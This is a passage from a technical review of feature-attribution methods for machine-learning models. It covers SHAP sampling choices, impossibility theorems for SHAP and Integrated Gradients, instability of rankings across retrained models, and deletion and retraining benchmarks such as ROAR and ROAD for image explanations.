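Janzing and colleagues think the shortcut was right and the definition wrong. They argue that a program's inputs cause its output, whatever causes what in the outside world, so to find out what one input does, we should set it by hand and leave the others as they usually are. If we only observe that x₂ is 1, we also learn that x₁ is 1, so Model A's expected output goes up even though x₂ has no effect on it.

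Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's real features from the numbers entered into the program. Anyone can type in a different weight and leave the other inputs alone, even though a real patient's weight can't change while everything else about them stays fixed. Marginal sampling therefore needs no theory of how weight and waist size influence each other. It also guarantees that a feature the model ignores gets a score of zero. Janzing and colleagues warn against trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional distribution, which they think would make the scores worse.

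Their experiments add less than this argument does. In one, they repeatedly fitted linear models to a few features from a smartphone motion dataset and compared both kinds of score with each feature's weight times its distance from average. Marginal scores came much closer. But for a linear model, weight times distance from average is the marginal score, so the comparison assumes the definition it seems to support.

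*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right sampling depends on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant wants to know about the bank's model, so the paper favours marginal scores in that case. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they ranked the features by score and reset them to the average one at a time, up to ten. The predicted risk fell far more quickly under the marginal ranking than under the conditional one.

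That result was also guaranteed, because resetting a feature to its average in a logistic regression lowers the log-odds of default by exactly the feature's marginal score. No other ranking could have lowered them faster. Still, the experiment shows that conditional scores can credit a feature the bank's formula barely uses, and an applicant who worked on that feature would gain little. Marginal scores are not a full guide to action either, because paying off a debt may change several other features.

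### Being true to the data

Conditional scores make more sense when we use the model only to learn about the world. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, picked 40 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They trained a Lasso model, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero. Lasso tends to keep a few genes from a correlated group and drop the rest, and it can easily drop one that affects the response.

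A gene that Lasso dropped gets a marginal score of zero, while conditional scores split the credit among genes that carry similar information. When Chen and colleagues ranked the genes by average score size, the conditional ranking included more of the 40 true genes at every cutoff. A biologist choosing which genes to test next would prefer that ranking, even though it credits genes whose coefficient is zero.

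The biologist could also keep marginal sampling and switch from Lasso to Elastic Net, a related model that spreads its coefficients over correlated features. Marginal scores for Elastic Net recovered about as many true genes as conditional scores for Lasso. Elastic Net took seconds to fit, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. The experiment therefore supports sharing credit among correlated genes, whether through the model or through conditional sampling. Chen and colleagues used linear models in all their experiments, and their method for conditional scores assumes that the features follow a joint normal distribution.

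Another argument for conditional scores is that they can help test for bias. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using 25,535 people from a US health survey. They left body mass index out of the model, but it still received conditional credit because it is correlated with waist circumference. Race could receive credit in the same way if a lender removed it from the data and the model relied on postcodes instead. Chen and colleagues concede that a plain correlation analysis can also find such substitutes.

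A conditional score shows that a feature carries information about the output, but not that the model would have behaved differently if the feature had been different, or that the feature causes the outcome. In the gene experiment, Chen and colleagues knew the 40 causes because they had chosen them. In real data, a gene may receive credit only because it is correlated with a cause. Many researchers nevertheless use SHAP and LIME scores to draw conclusions about the world that produced the data.

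### Problems with each kind of sampling

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two a catch-22. Exact conditional scores for n features require knowledge of 2ⁿ distributions, so explaining a model means building a second model of how its features are related. The scores also depend on which features are included.

Suppose a model outputs 1 only if P and Q are both 1, and P and Q are independent, each 0 or 1 with equal chance. At (1, 1), each gets a score of 0.375. Adding R, an exact copy of Q, to the list of features raises P's score to about 0.417 and gives Q and R about 0.167 each, or 0.333 together. The model's outputs have not changed, but P now looks much more important than Q. Kumar and colleagues note that if Q were a sensitive feature and R an innocent-looking one that always matched it, two fairness audits of the same function could produce different numbers.

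Marginal scores have the opposite weakness, since they depend on the model's outputs for inputs unlike any in its training data. Kumar and colleagues give the example of an analyst who adds a third feature, x₃ = x₁x₂, to a dataset. Marginal sampling keeps x₁ and x₂ but draws x₃ from another row, which almost always breaks the equation. Training did nothing to make the model's outputs sensible for such inputs.

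A third model shows how this can affect the scores. Suppose Model C agrees with A and B on (0, 0) and (1, 1), but outputs 0 for (0, 1) and 9 for (1, 0). Its marginal scores at (1, 1) are (2.5, −2). They add up to 0.5 as they should, but their size and the minus sign come entirely from one input that never occurs. The scores describe the function correctly, as Janzing and colleagues could fairly reply, but someone who will only use the model on real cases learns very little from them. Tests that delete parts of an image have a similar problem with unfamiliar inputs.

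These weaknesses matter for audits. Slack and colleagues found that LIME and SHAP could fail to flag race in a classifier that decided by race alone, so a low score for race does not prove that a model ignores it.

Some researchers have tried to avoid the choice by adding causal knowledge. Frye and colleagues proposed asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over feature orders in which causes come before their effects. If x₁ is known to cause x₂, both Model A and Model B get (0.5, 0), so all the credit in Model B goes to x₁, which the model doesn't use. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes splitting a feature's total effect into direct and indirect parts, which would at least show that x₁ affects Model B only through x₂. Both proposals require causal knowledge that the data may not reveal, and Kumar and colleagues consider the sensitivity of asymmetric values to this knowledge a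 serious limitation.

Janzing and colleagues have the better argument when the goal is to explain what a particular model computes, as long as the user checks that the model behaves reasonably on unfamiliar inputs. Sharing credit among correlated features is sensible for discovery, though. Chen and colleagues suggest rewriting correlated features in terms of independent underlying factors, which would make both kinds of sampling give the same scores, but such factors are hard to find.

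### When many models fit equally well

Models A and B may also be two versions of one model, trained on the same data with different random seeds. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by three independent researchers, ask whether one ranking of the features could serve for all such versions. They want the ranking to have three properties:

- Faithful: if a model gives feature j a higher importance score than feature k, the ranking puts j above k.
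- Stable: the ranking is the same for every version of the model.
- Complete: the ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

Here, a ranking that follows a model's SHAP scores counts as "faithful" even if those scores are misleading. The term "complete" is unrelated to the completeness axiom, which requires the scores to add up to the change in output.

The theorem's main premise is what Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property, after Kurosawa's film about witnesses who contradict each other. It holds if, for any two features in a correlated group, some version of the model gives the first a higher score and another version gives the second a higher score. The proof is short. A complete ranking must put one of the two features above the other, say x₁ above x₂. Because the ranking is stable, it also applies to a version that gives x₂ the higher score, and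 it is not faithful to that version. Marginal scores for Models A and B are an example, since no single ranking can match both (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5).

The conclusion nearly restates the premise, and Caraker and colleagues describe the proof as deliberately simple. The important question is when retraining reverses the order. They show that it can if the two features are interchangeable in the data and the model family has no built-in preference between them, because swapping the features then produces an equally accurate model with the scores swapped. If the training procedure is also symmetric and never produces exact ties, each order occurs half the time, though they admit that their argument against ties is informal. Real features are also rarely interchangeable. For example, income and debt may be strongly correlated without being equally useful for predicting default.

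Stability is also unnecessary for some purposes. If a bank uses Model A, then (0.5, 0) correctly describes what Model A does, even if retraining might have produced Model B. Caraker and colleagues accept this. Their result is a warning to people who train one model, see x₁ ranked first and conclude that x₁ is what matters in the data. They say it is not a criticism of SHAP's calculation for any one model.

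### What averaging over models buys

The preprint's remedy, called DASH, is to train several models with different seeds and average the absolute values of their SHAP scores. The deployed model and its predictions stay the same. Averaging the scores of Models A and B gives (0.25, 0.25), which is also what conditional sampling gives for either model alone. An analyst can correctly infer from the equal scores that the data cannot separate the two features, but the scores are wrong as a description of Model A because they give half of the credit to x₂.

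Averaging over M independently trained models divides the variance of each score by M. If Δ is the true gap between two features' average scores and σ is the standard deviation of that gap from one model to the next, the number of models needed to get the order right 95% of the time is about

M = 2.71 × σ²/Δ²

This helps only if the two features actually differ. If they are exactly interchangeable, the averaged difference shrinks as M grows but is still equally likely to be positive or negative. A set of 25 models will almost never produce an exact tie, so the user needs a rule for declaring one. Caraker and colleagues propose a statistical test that treats two features as tied if their average difference is within 1.96 standard errors of zero.

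In the preprint's simulations, averaging over 25 models reduced the rate at which the order of two correlated features flipped from 16–19% to 3–4%. That is a large improvement, but the executive summary gives a rate below 1% for 25 or more models. For one pair of features in a breast cancer dataset, the perimeter and area of cell nuclei, the rate was still 29.8% with 25 models. The preprint reports that it fell to zero with 50, although the formula above implies that this pair needs about 120 models and that 50 would still get the order wrong about 14% of the time.

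### How well the preprint's claims are supported

The central theorem is easy to check by hand. Caraker and colleagues have also written their proofs in Lean, a program that verifies each logical step, and report 305 verified theorems and lemmas. They found two inconsistencies in their own assumptions while translating the argument. However, Lean cannot confirm that the assumptions describe how real models train, and several of the more specific claims depend on assumptions that look doubtful.

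One of these concerns gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The idealised formula predicts that the model will use the dominant feature of a correlated group 1/(1 − ρ²) times as often as the others, where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, the predicted ratio is 5.26. The ratios measured in the preprint range from 1.30 to 2.49, depending on tree depth. Caraker and colleagues add a correction factor and describe such formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions.

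Their claim that Lasso keeps exactly one feature from each correlated group, at any correlation above zero, is wrong as stated. If two features have equal effects, equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, then with unlimited data the Lasso problem has a single solution, which gives both the same coefficient, so Lasso keeps both or drops both.

The preprint also claims that conditional SHAP cannot solve the problem when two correlated features have equal causal effects and play the same causal role. This is plausible for the order of the scores, but it does not account for their size. If a model outputs x₁, and x₁ and x₂ are standard normal features with a correlation of 0.99, the marginal scores at (1, 1) are 1 and 0, while the conditional scores are 0.505 and 0.495. Retraining could still reverse the order, but few people would care about such a small difference. The accompanying experiment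 does not settle the question, because it used the SHAP software's interventional mode, a form of marginal sampling. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that this mode does not exactly implement conditional SHAP.

The general idea has the strongest outside support. Caraker and colleagues cite 2023 work in which Laberge and colleagues looked for agreement among many good models and concluded that feature rankings are inherently partial. The gene experiment by Chen and colleagues also fits, since a sparse model can leave out informative features that are correlated with the ones it keeps. The estimate of how common the problem is comes from the preprint's own survey, which found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. The preprint's code is public, which should make its figures easier to check. Some need checking because, for two features with a correlation of 0.9 and true effects that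 differ by 0.2, one table gives a flip rate of 48% and a finer set of simulations gives 0%.

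## What the axioms behind SHAP and Integrated Gradients do not guarantee

SHAP scores can mislead even when no features are correlated and the software computes every score exactly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proves this for a family of methods that also includes Integrated Gradients. These methods satisfy axioms, which are exact properties that hold for every model. The axioms imply little about what happens to the output when a feature changes, although users often take them as a reason to rely on the scores.

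### Completeness and linearity

A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output over the baseline:

a₁ + … + aₙ = f(x) − E[f(X′)]

Here X′ is an input drawn from the baseline distribution. If the baseline is a single input x′, the right-hand side is f(x) − f(x′). Game theorists call the same property efficiency.

Linearity, in the sense that Bilodeau and colleagues use, applies to models that are sums of one-feature functions, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ). Each feature must get the score that it would get if its own function were the whole model:

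aᵢ(f, x) = aᵢ(fᵢ, xᵢ)

The functions fᵢ can have any shape, so this covers far more than linear models. For such a model, the two conditions together imply that the score of feature i must be fᵢ(xᵢ) − E[fᵢ(X′ᵢ)].

Axioms are attractive partly because they can settle which method to use. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), the Shapley value is the only attribution method with four properties: efficiency, symmetry (features that contribute equally get equal scores), uninformativeness (a feature with no influence gets zero) and additivity (the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their scores). Sundararajan and colleagues argued for Integrated Gradients in a similar way. According to *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation*, one of their axioms is implementation invariance, which requires that two networks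 get the same scores if they give the same output for every input, even if they differ internally.

Sarpong and Commey add that an axiom is a theorem about a method, so it stays true when the dataset or architecture changes, which is not guaranteed for a benchmark result. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* says completeness is useful because it keeps the scores on roughly the same scale as the model's output. But the paper also takes a positive score to mean that the feature generally increases the predicted risk, which does not follow from completeness.

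### Three functions of one feature

Take a model with a single feature t, a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, and consider three versions of it.

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Attribution to t | Effect of raising t slightly above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁: 3t up to t = 1, then 4 − t | 0 | 2 | +2 | Output falls |
| h₂: t | 0 | 2 | +2 | Output rises |
| h₃: t up to t = 1, then 2 − t | 0 | 0 | 0 | Output falls |

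Because there is only one feature, completeness alone determines the attributions. Integrated Gradients computes them by averaging the slope along the line and multiplying by the distance, which is 2. For h₁ the slope is 3 over the first half of the line and −1 over the second, so the average is 1 and the attribution is +2. For h₃ the slopes of 1 and −1 cancel, so the attribution is 0.

A user who sees a score of +2 cannot tell whether raising the feature would raise or lower the output. Showing the prediction alongside the score does not help, because h₁ and h₂ both output 2. A user who sees a score of 0 for h₃ may conclude that the feature does not matter, even though every small change to it changes the output.

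For h₁, every input between 1 and 4, not only 2, has a positive attribution and a negative slope, so someone who took the attribution's sign as the direction of the slope would be wrong over three quarters of the range from 0 to 4.

These scores are all calculated correctly. Moving from 0 to 2 raises h₁ by 2 in total, and completeness guarantees that the attributions add up to that total. It does not constrain how the function changes along the way, but someone considering a small change needs to know whether the function is rising or falling at the end of the path. The plain gradient does not satisfy completeness, but it gives −1, 1 and −1, which is the right direction in all three cases.

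### From the example to a theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues turn this into a general result by treating the user as someone running a hypothesis test. The user wants to know something about how the model behaves close to x, for instance whether raising one feature slightly would raise the output. The two hypotheses, H₀ and H₁, are each true of some models. A test is any rule, possibly randomized, for choosing between them based on the attribution.

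They score a test on its worst cases. Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models for which H₀ is true, that the test picks H₀. Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models for which H₁ is true, that the test picks H₁. Someone who ignores the attribution and picks H₁ with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p. The theorem is that for any complete and linear method, and any test built on its scores,

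specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so no such test is guaranteed to do better than a biased coin.

The result needs two assumptions. First, some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood in question, as 0 lies well away from 2 in the example. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to let a function change far from x while staying the same near x. Neural networks easily meet the second assumption, since a few ReLUs are enough to build h₁.

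The idea of the proof is the same as in the example:

1. Pick one pattern of behaviour near x for which H₀ is true, and another for which H₁ is true.
2. Extend each pattern to a full function of this one feature. Bend the functions away from x until both have the same difference between their output at x and their average output over the baseline.
3. Completeness and linearity now force the two attributions to be identical, with that difference as the score for this feature and zero for all the others.
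4. The test sees the same attribution twice, so it picks H₁ with the same probability p both times. Its sensitivity is therefore at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p.

The theorem is about what users cannot infer from methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients do. It holds however cleverly the user reads the scores and however accurately the software estimates them. Unlike the impossibility result of Caraker and colleagues, it does not depend on retraining or on correlated features. Sarpong and Commey describe a different claim when they summarise the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

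### Trained networks and a clinical trial

A worst-case theorem does not show whether ordinary trained networks behave like h₁, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments with networks trained on tabular data and on images. They took their questions from two common uses of attribution. One is recourse, where a person wants to know which change would improve the outcome, and the other is detecting spurious features, which a model should not rely on. They varied the cut-off for the score and plotted the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity as a curve.

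The curves for SHAP and Integrated Gradients often lay close to the diagonal that random guessing would produce. This is the most useful evidence in the paper against the suspicion that the theorem concerns only contrived functions. However, the paper gives no summary number, such as the area under each curve, so readers have to judge by eye how close the curves are to the diagonal. The networks were also trained for the experiment, and models in commercial use may be smoother or rougher.

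The paper cites a real misreading from medicine. In *Nature*, Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to study the eligibility criteria of cancer trials, the rules that decide which patients may take part. The outcome was the hazard ratio, which compares the death rate under the treatment with that under the alternative. They took a Shapley value close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio.

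Suppose a trial has two criteria, and the hazard ratio is 0.80 with neither of them, 0.70 with only the first, 0.80 with only the second and 0.90 with both. The first criterion lowers the ratio by 0.10 when it is added first and raises it by 0.10 when it is added second, so its Shapley value is exactly zero. Yet dropping it when both criteria are in place would change the ratio from 0.90 to 0.80. A near-zero value may mean that a criterion is harmless or that it has large effects that cancel out, and the researcher has to drop it and recompute the ratio to learn which. The Shapley values in the *Nature* paper therefore could not establish that the criteria had no effect, though this example does not show that any of them were misjudged.

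### Asking the model a stated question

Recomputing with the criterion removed is a small example of the alternative that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, which is to write down the question first and then answer it by running the model repeatedly on inputs chosen for that question. For the h functions, the question is whether a slightly higher t would raise the output. Running h₁ at 2.1 gives 1.9, which is lower than 2, so one extra evaluation answers the question for h₁, which no complete attribution could do.

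Questions about several features at once need more evaluations. If the behaviour of interest occurs in at least 1% of the neighbourhood, 300 random queries will miss it at most about 5% of the time. Exact SHAP also needs many evaluations. Ten features make 1,024 feature sets, and filling in the missing values from just 20 background rows brings the total to 20,480 evaluations.

Querying the model directly also has limits. The queries can miss rare behaviour or test inputs that would never occur, and the person asking needs access to the model, which a loan applicant seldom has. The biggest obstacle may be that many people who compute attributions have no precise question yet and want a first look at what the model is doing. Attributions can still suggest where to look, as long as someone then checks the suggestion against the model.

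### How far the result reaches

One objection is that worst cases are rare. Sensitivity and specificity here are minimums over every model in a rich class, so a single awkward function can lower them. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their theorem is a worst-case result. How often an attribution misleads in a particular application has to be measured, and the rate may well differ between a credit model and an image classifier.

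The theorem does not apply to simple models. For a linear model, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its value and the average, so anyone who knows the input and the average can recover the weight exactly. But the score and the weight can have opposite signs. The loan applicant with a below-average income had a score of −20 for income, although earning more would have raised the total.

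Partial knowledge of the model can also be enough to tell which way a feature moves the output. If a lender can certify that the output always moves in one direction as income rises, that rules out h₁ and h₃, and a score of +2 for an increase from the baseline means that the output goes up with income. The theorem also covers only the marginal version of SHAP, because conditional scores break linearity when features are correlated. But the two versions coincide when the features are independent, so the theorem still applies to conditional SHAP in that case.

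Attributions for a linear model can mislead a user who wants to learn about the world rather than the model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients all give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target but help a model cancel noise. Suppose a thermometer's reading is the true temperature plus some drift, and the model subtracts a separate measurement of the drift. The drift measurement gets a non-zero score because the model uses it, but by itself it carries no information about the temperature.

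A more principled defence is that Shapley values were never meant to predict the effect of a change, just as one member's fair share of a team's past winnings doesn't predict what that member could add tomorrow. On this view, +2 is the right answer for h₁, and the user is wrong to treat it as advice. The defence works, but it gives up much of what made attributions attractive, because applicants, doctors and auditors mostly want to know what would happen if something were different.

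Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach a broader negative conclusion by asking how much an explanation narrows down the model. They take all the functions the model might be and keep those that match its prediction at x. From these, they then keep only the functions that would also receive the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the second set has a lower Rademacher complexity than the first, meaning it is less able to fit random labels. An explanation that just repeats the prediction is uninformative, even though it is perfectly faithful, because it rules out no further functions.

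By this standard, SHAP is uninformative if we know only that the model is a decision tree, but informative if we also know that the tree is shallow. The gradient, which did well on the h functions, also fails once the class of models is rich enough. For example, the function t + 0.001 sin(5000t) stays within 0.001 of a straight line, but its slope varies between −4 and 6, so the slope at one point predicts how the function changes only for very small changes in t.

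Günther and colleagues conclude that the problem is explaining arbitrarily complex functions one point at a time, rather than any particular method. How informative such an explanation is depends largely on what we can assume about the model. We know more about a trained network than that it is differentiable, but few developers can prove that theirs is smooth. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose such properties or report explanations that hold throughout a region around the input.

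### Changing the game that SHAP plays

Other critics keep the Shapley value but criticize the quantities SHAP computes it from. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe a model with two features, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. If x₁ is 1, the output is 1 whatever x₂ is. If x₁ is 0, the output is 1.5 when x₂ is 1 and −0.5 when x₂ is 0. All four inputs are equally likely, and the input to explain is (1, 1).

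SHAP can give a score of 0 to the only feature that matters for a prediction. Suppose a model with two features outputs 1 for a given input, where fixing x₁ guarantees that output and changing x₂ alone does not affect it. The model's average output is 0.75, which rises to 1 if we fix only x₁ and to 1.25 if we fix only x₂. The first feature therefore adds 0.25 when it is fixed first and −0.25 when it is fixed second, which average to a SHAP score of 0. The second feature adds 0.5 when it is fixed first and nothing when it is fixed second, so its score is 0.25. In a three-feature example, the only relevant feature also scores 0, while the two irrelevant features score about 0.083 and −0.5.

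To address the objection that such models are artificially discontinuous, Létoffé and colleagues also give a family of continuous functions with a limit on how steep they can be, and the relevant feature still scores 0. These examples do not depend on correlated features or sampling error, so better software would not help. The scores are not clearly wrong, because learning that x₂ is 1 raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25 for someone who does not yet know x₁. But they mislead a reader who wants to know what the prediction depends on once all the features are known.

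Their repair changes the value function v(S), which they call the characteristic function. Instead of an average output, v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature example, this gives the correct scores of 1 and 0. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) had already attributed the problem to the characteristic function rather than to Shapley values as such. *The Explanation Game* (2025) agrees, and argues that rival proposals that abandon the Shapley value can also give unsatisfactory scores.

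The repaired scores are 1 for h₁, h₂ and h₃, so a user would no longer dismiss the feature in h₃ but still could not tell which way any of the outputs moves. They also remain 0.5 and 0.5 for both AND and OR, so they do not distinguish the two functions.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the repaired scores with ordinary SHAP on eleven datasets. They measured the overlap between the two feature rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, with more weight on the top few features. The average overlap was 0.84 on the small iris dataset and about 0.7 on another, but close to 0 on MNIST. They describe this as essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the first two datasets. This comparison doesn't establish which ranking is better, because it measures only how far SHAP departs from their definition of importance.

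Other papers address the foundations without taking a side on how people use the scores. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) gives careful proofs that only the Shapley values satisfy the axioms and that a weighted regression computes them, two results Lundberg and Lee relied on. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which is mainly about database queries, notes recent doubts about SHAP's theoretical guarantees and suggests other measures derived from the Shapley value that might address them.

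Létoffé and colleagues quote another kind of defence, in which SHAP's users acknowledge the published limitations but point to discoveries in leading journals and to more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's paper by May 2025. Citations show that a method is popular, and Létoffé and colleagues are right that popularity cannot establish rigour. The discoveries are better evidence where researchers confirmed them by experiment, though it is then the experiment that supports them. Létoffé and colleagues want the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP reassessed. The obvious ones to start with are those that rest on a score's sign, or on its being near zero, and that nobody has checked by changing the feature.

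## Deletion and retraining tests for image explanations

A researcher can check an attribution by removing the features it ranks highest and measuring how far the model's output falls. This became a common way to score explanations of image classifiers. The drop serves as a proxy for the explanation's quality, but it also depends on what replaces the removed pixels and whether the model is retrained on the altered images.

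### Pixel flipping, deletion and insertion

The test began with handwritten digits. Their pixels are nearly all black or white, so testers could simply invert them. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) traces the name "pixel flipping" to the fact that the early versions altered individual pixels. Pixels in a colour photograph have no obvious opposite. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to photographs by altering regions in order of their heatmap score. If x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k steps, the score is the average over many images of

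1/(L + 1) × Σₖ (f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)), with k running from 0 to L

and higher is better. For example, if a class probability starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.4 and then 0.1, the score is 0.43. Altering the same two regions in the opposite order might give 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, for a score of 0.30.

Samek and colleagues wanted a measure that did not depend on a person's impression of the map. A heatmap that covers a whole handwritten 3 looks sensible but doesn't show what distinguishes the 3 from an 8. They found that Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) did better on their test than gradients and an older method, deconvolution, across three collections of photographs. LRP passes the model's output back through the layers so that the pixel scores add up to that output. All five researchers had also helped develop LRP, and their test extends one from the paper that introduced it.

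*RISE* (2018) presents an attribution method and two tests that became widely used. The deletion test removes pixels in order of attribution score, highest first, and plots the class probability; a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion test adds pixels in the same order to an image without content, and a larger area is better. Similar tests for text are called comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

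According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion favours maps that pick out a few regions sharply, because the probability then drops early, while insertion favours spread-out maps, because they add useful secondary information sooner. The paper uses this difference to explain why RISE does well on insertion and the paper's own method does well on deletion. It argues for preferring deletion because the first steps stay close to the real photograph, whereas insertion starts from a black image.

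### Missing information or an unfamiliar image

A photograph with thousands of grey pixels is unlike anything in the classifier's training data. The output may fall because the model has lost the evidence it relied on, or because the image is so unfamiliar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much this unfamiliarity matters. They took ResNet-50, a common image classifier with an accuracy of 76.68% on ImageNet, and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every image with the mean colour. Accuracy fell to 0.5%. When they trained a new network on images altered in the same way, it reached 63.53%.

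So most of the information needed for the task was still there. The original network lost 76 points, about 63 of them because it could not use what remained. An explanation could therefore score well on an ordinary deletion test by selecting pixels whose removal disrupts the network, whether or not the network had relied on them.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues built their benchmark, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), around this comparison:

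1. Train a network and compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from random starting weights on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and average over five training runs.

If an explanation identifies the useful pixels, removing its highest-scoring pixels should lower the retrained model's accuracy. Hooker and colleagues ran this test on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of bird species) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes). They compared the attribution methods with two controls that ignore the model, a random ranking and an edge detector. They also ran the reverse test, which keeps the highest-scoring pixels and removes the rest, so higher accuracy indicates a better explanation. They trained five networks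 on each of 540 altered datasets, for a total of 2,700 training runs.

| Accuracy of the retrained network (%) | ImageNet, top 90% removed | Birdsnap, top 90% removed | Birdsnap, only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 63.53 | 38.12 | 37.24 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 44.33 | 44.81 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 57.51 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 62.64 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 | 62.59 |
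| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 12.40 | 55.32 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 9.23 | 55.03 |

The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did worse than the random ranking on all three datasets when 90% of the pixels were removed. Hooker and colleagues write that this held at every level of removal, but their figures show Guided Backpropagation slightly ahead of random at 10%. Ordinary SmoothGrad was no better than random in most cases and was often worse than a single map.

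Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the maps from the noisy copies of an image before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. The table shows the versions that start from the plain gradient. Hooker and colleagues called these results important progress but could not explain them. They noticed that both methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image.

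### What retraining can hide

Retraining removes one confound but changes the question. The new network need not use the same pixels as the network that produced the explanation. Take an image with three pixels, p, q and r, where p and q are always equal, r is noise, and the label is the value of p. The original model reads p and ignores the other two. If each pixel is 0 or 1 with equal chance, removing one of them has these effects:

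| Pixel removed | Accuracy of the original model | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| p, which the model uses | 50% | 100% |
| q, the copy it ignores | 100% | 100% |
| r, the noise | 100% | 100% |

An explanation that correctly ranks p first gets the same ROAR score as one that ranks the noise first or picks a pixel at random. In this case the plain deletion test gives the right answer. If we remove two pixels and retrain, the highest-scoring explanation ranks p and q on top, even though the model never uses q.

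Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a signal is gone. They recommend testing several levels of removal and looking for a sudden drop. A drop after pixels p and q are both removed would show that the data contain redundant pixels, but not which one the model uses.

Their demonstration on artificial data is similarly ambiguous. They generated 16 features that all share a large noise term, four of which also carry a faint signal about the label, and fitted a least-squares model. When they removed the other twelve features first, the original model soon failed, while a retrained model lost no accuracy until all twelve were gone. They concluded that retraining had exposed this as the worst possible ranking. But a least-squares model normally gives those twelve features non-zero weights, because subtracting them cancels the shared noise, as the drift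 measurement did for the thermometer. The plain deletion test therefore showed more accurately which features the model used, although ROAR showed more accurately which ones carried information about the label.

The holes in the altered images can cause another problem. Suppose a method always removes the top left corner from pictures of cats and the bottom right corner from pictures of dogs. A retrained network can tell the classes apart by the position of the hole, even if no useful pixel survives. Rong and colleagues identified this leak in 2022. If the network can see the mask M, the chain rule of information theory splits what the altered image X′ reveals about the label Y into two parts:

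I(X′; Y) = I(M; Y) + I(X′; Y | M)

The first term is the information about the class contained in the shape of the hole, and the second is the information added by the remaining pixels. A method may remove the right pixels, which lowers the second term, and still get a poor ROAR score because the first term is high. Rong and colleagues proposed ROAD (RemOve And Debias), which fills each hole with a blend of the neighbouring pixels and a little noise, so that the mask is hard to detect.

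### Why blurred maps score well

The clustered removal that Hooker and colleagues noticed matters a great deal. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two rankings that contain no information about any model, one that removes random pixels and one that removes a single random rectangle of the same area. On CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, a retrained network reached 71% accuracy when half of each image was removed as scattered pixels, but 28% when it was removed as a rectangle. With 90% removed, the figures were 62% and 5%. Neighbouring pixels are largely redundant, so a network can fill in scattered gaps, but a rectangle may remove the whole bird.

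Song and colleagues then blurred attribution maps before running the benchmark. Blurring uses neither the model nor the image, so it cannot add information about the model. Formally, if A is the map, k(A) the blurred map, X the image, and Z the model together with the choice of attribution method, the data processing inequality guarantees that

I(Z; k(A) | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

Yet the blurred maps scored better in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and in 78 of 81 under ROAD. The comparisons covered three datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal. Some of the differences were small.

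This does not quite prove that the better scores were undeserved. Blurring adds no information to a noisy map, but it might still make the map more accurate, as averaging often does for noisy measurements. The random rectangle is stronger evidence because a random ranking has no signal for blurring to recover. Song and colleagues also found that the smoothness of the masks predicted most of the variation in ROAR scores among methods, with an R² between 0.82 and 0.95. They recommend reporting a measure of smoothness next to the score. Part of the lead that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad had over the other methods may come from the shape of the regions they remove.

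### Keeping the top pixels instead

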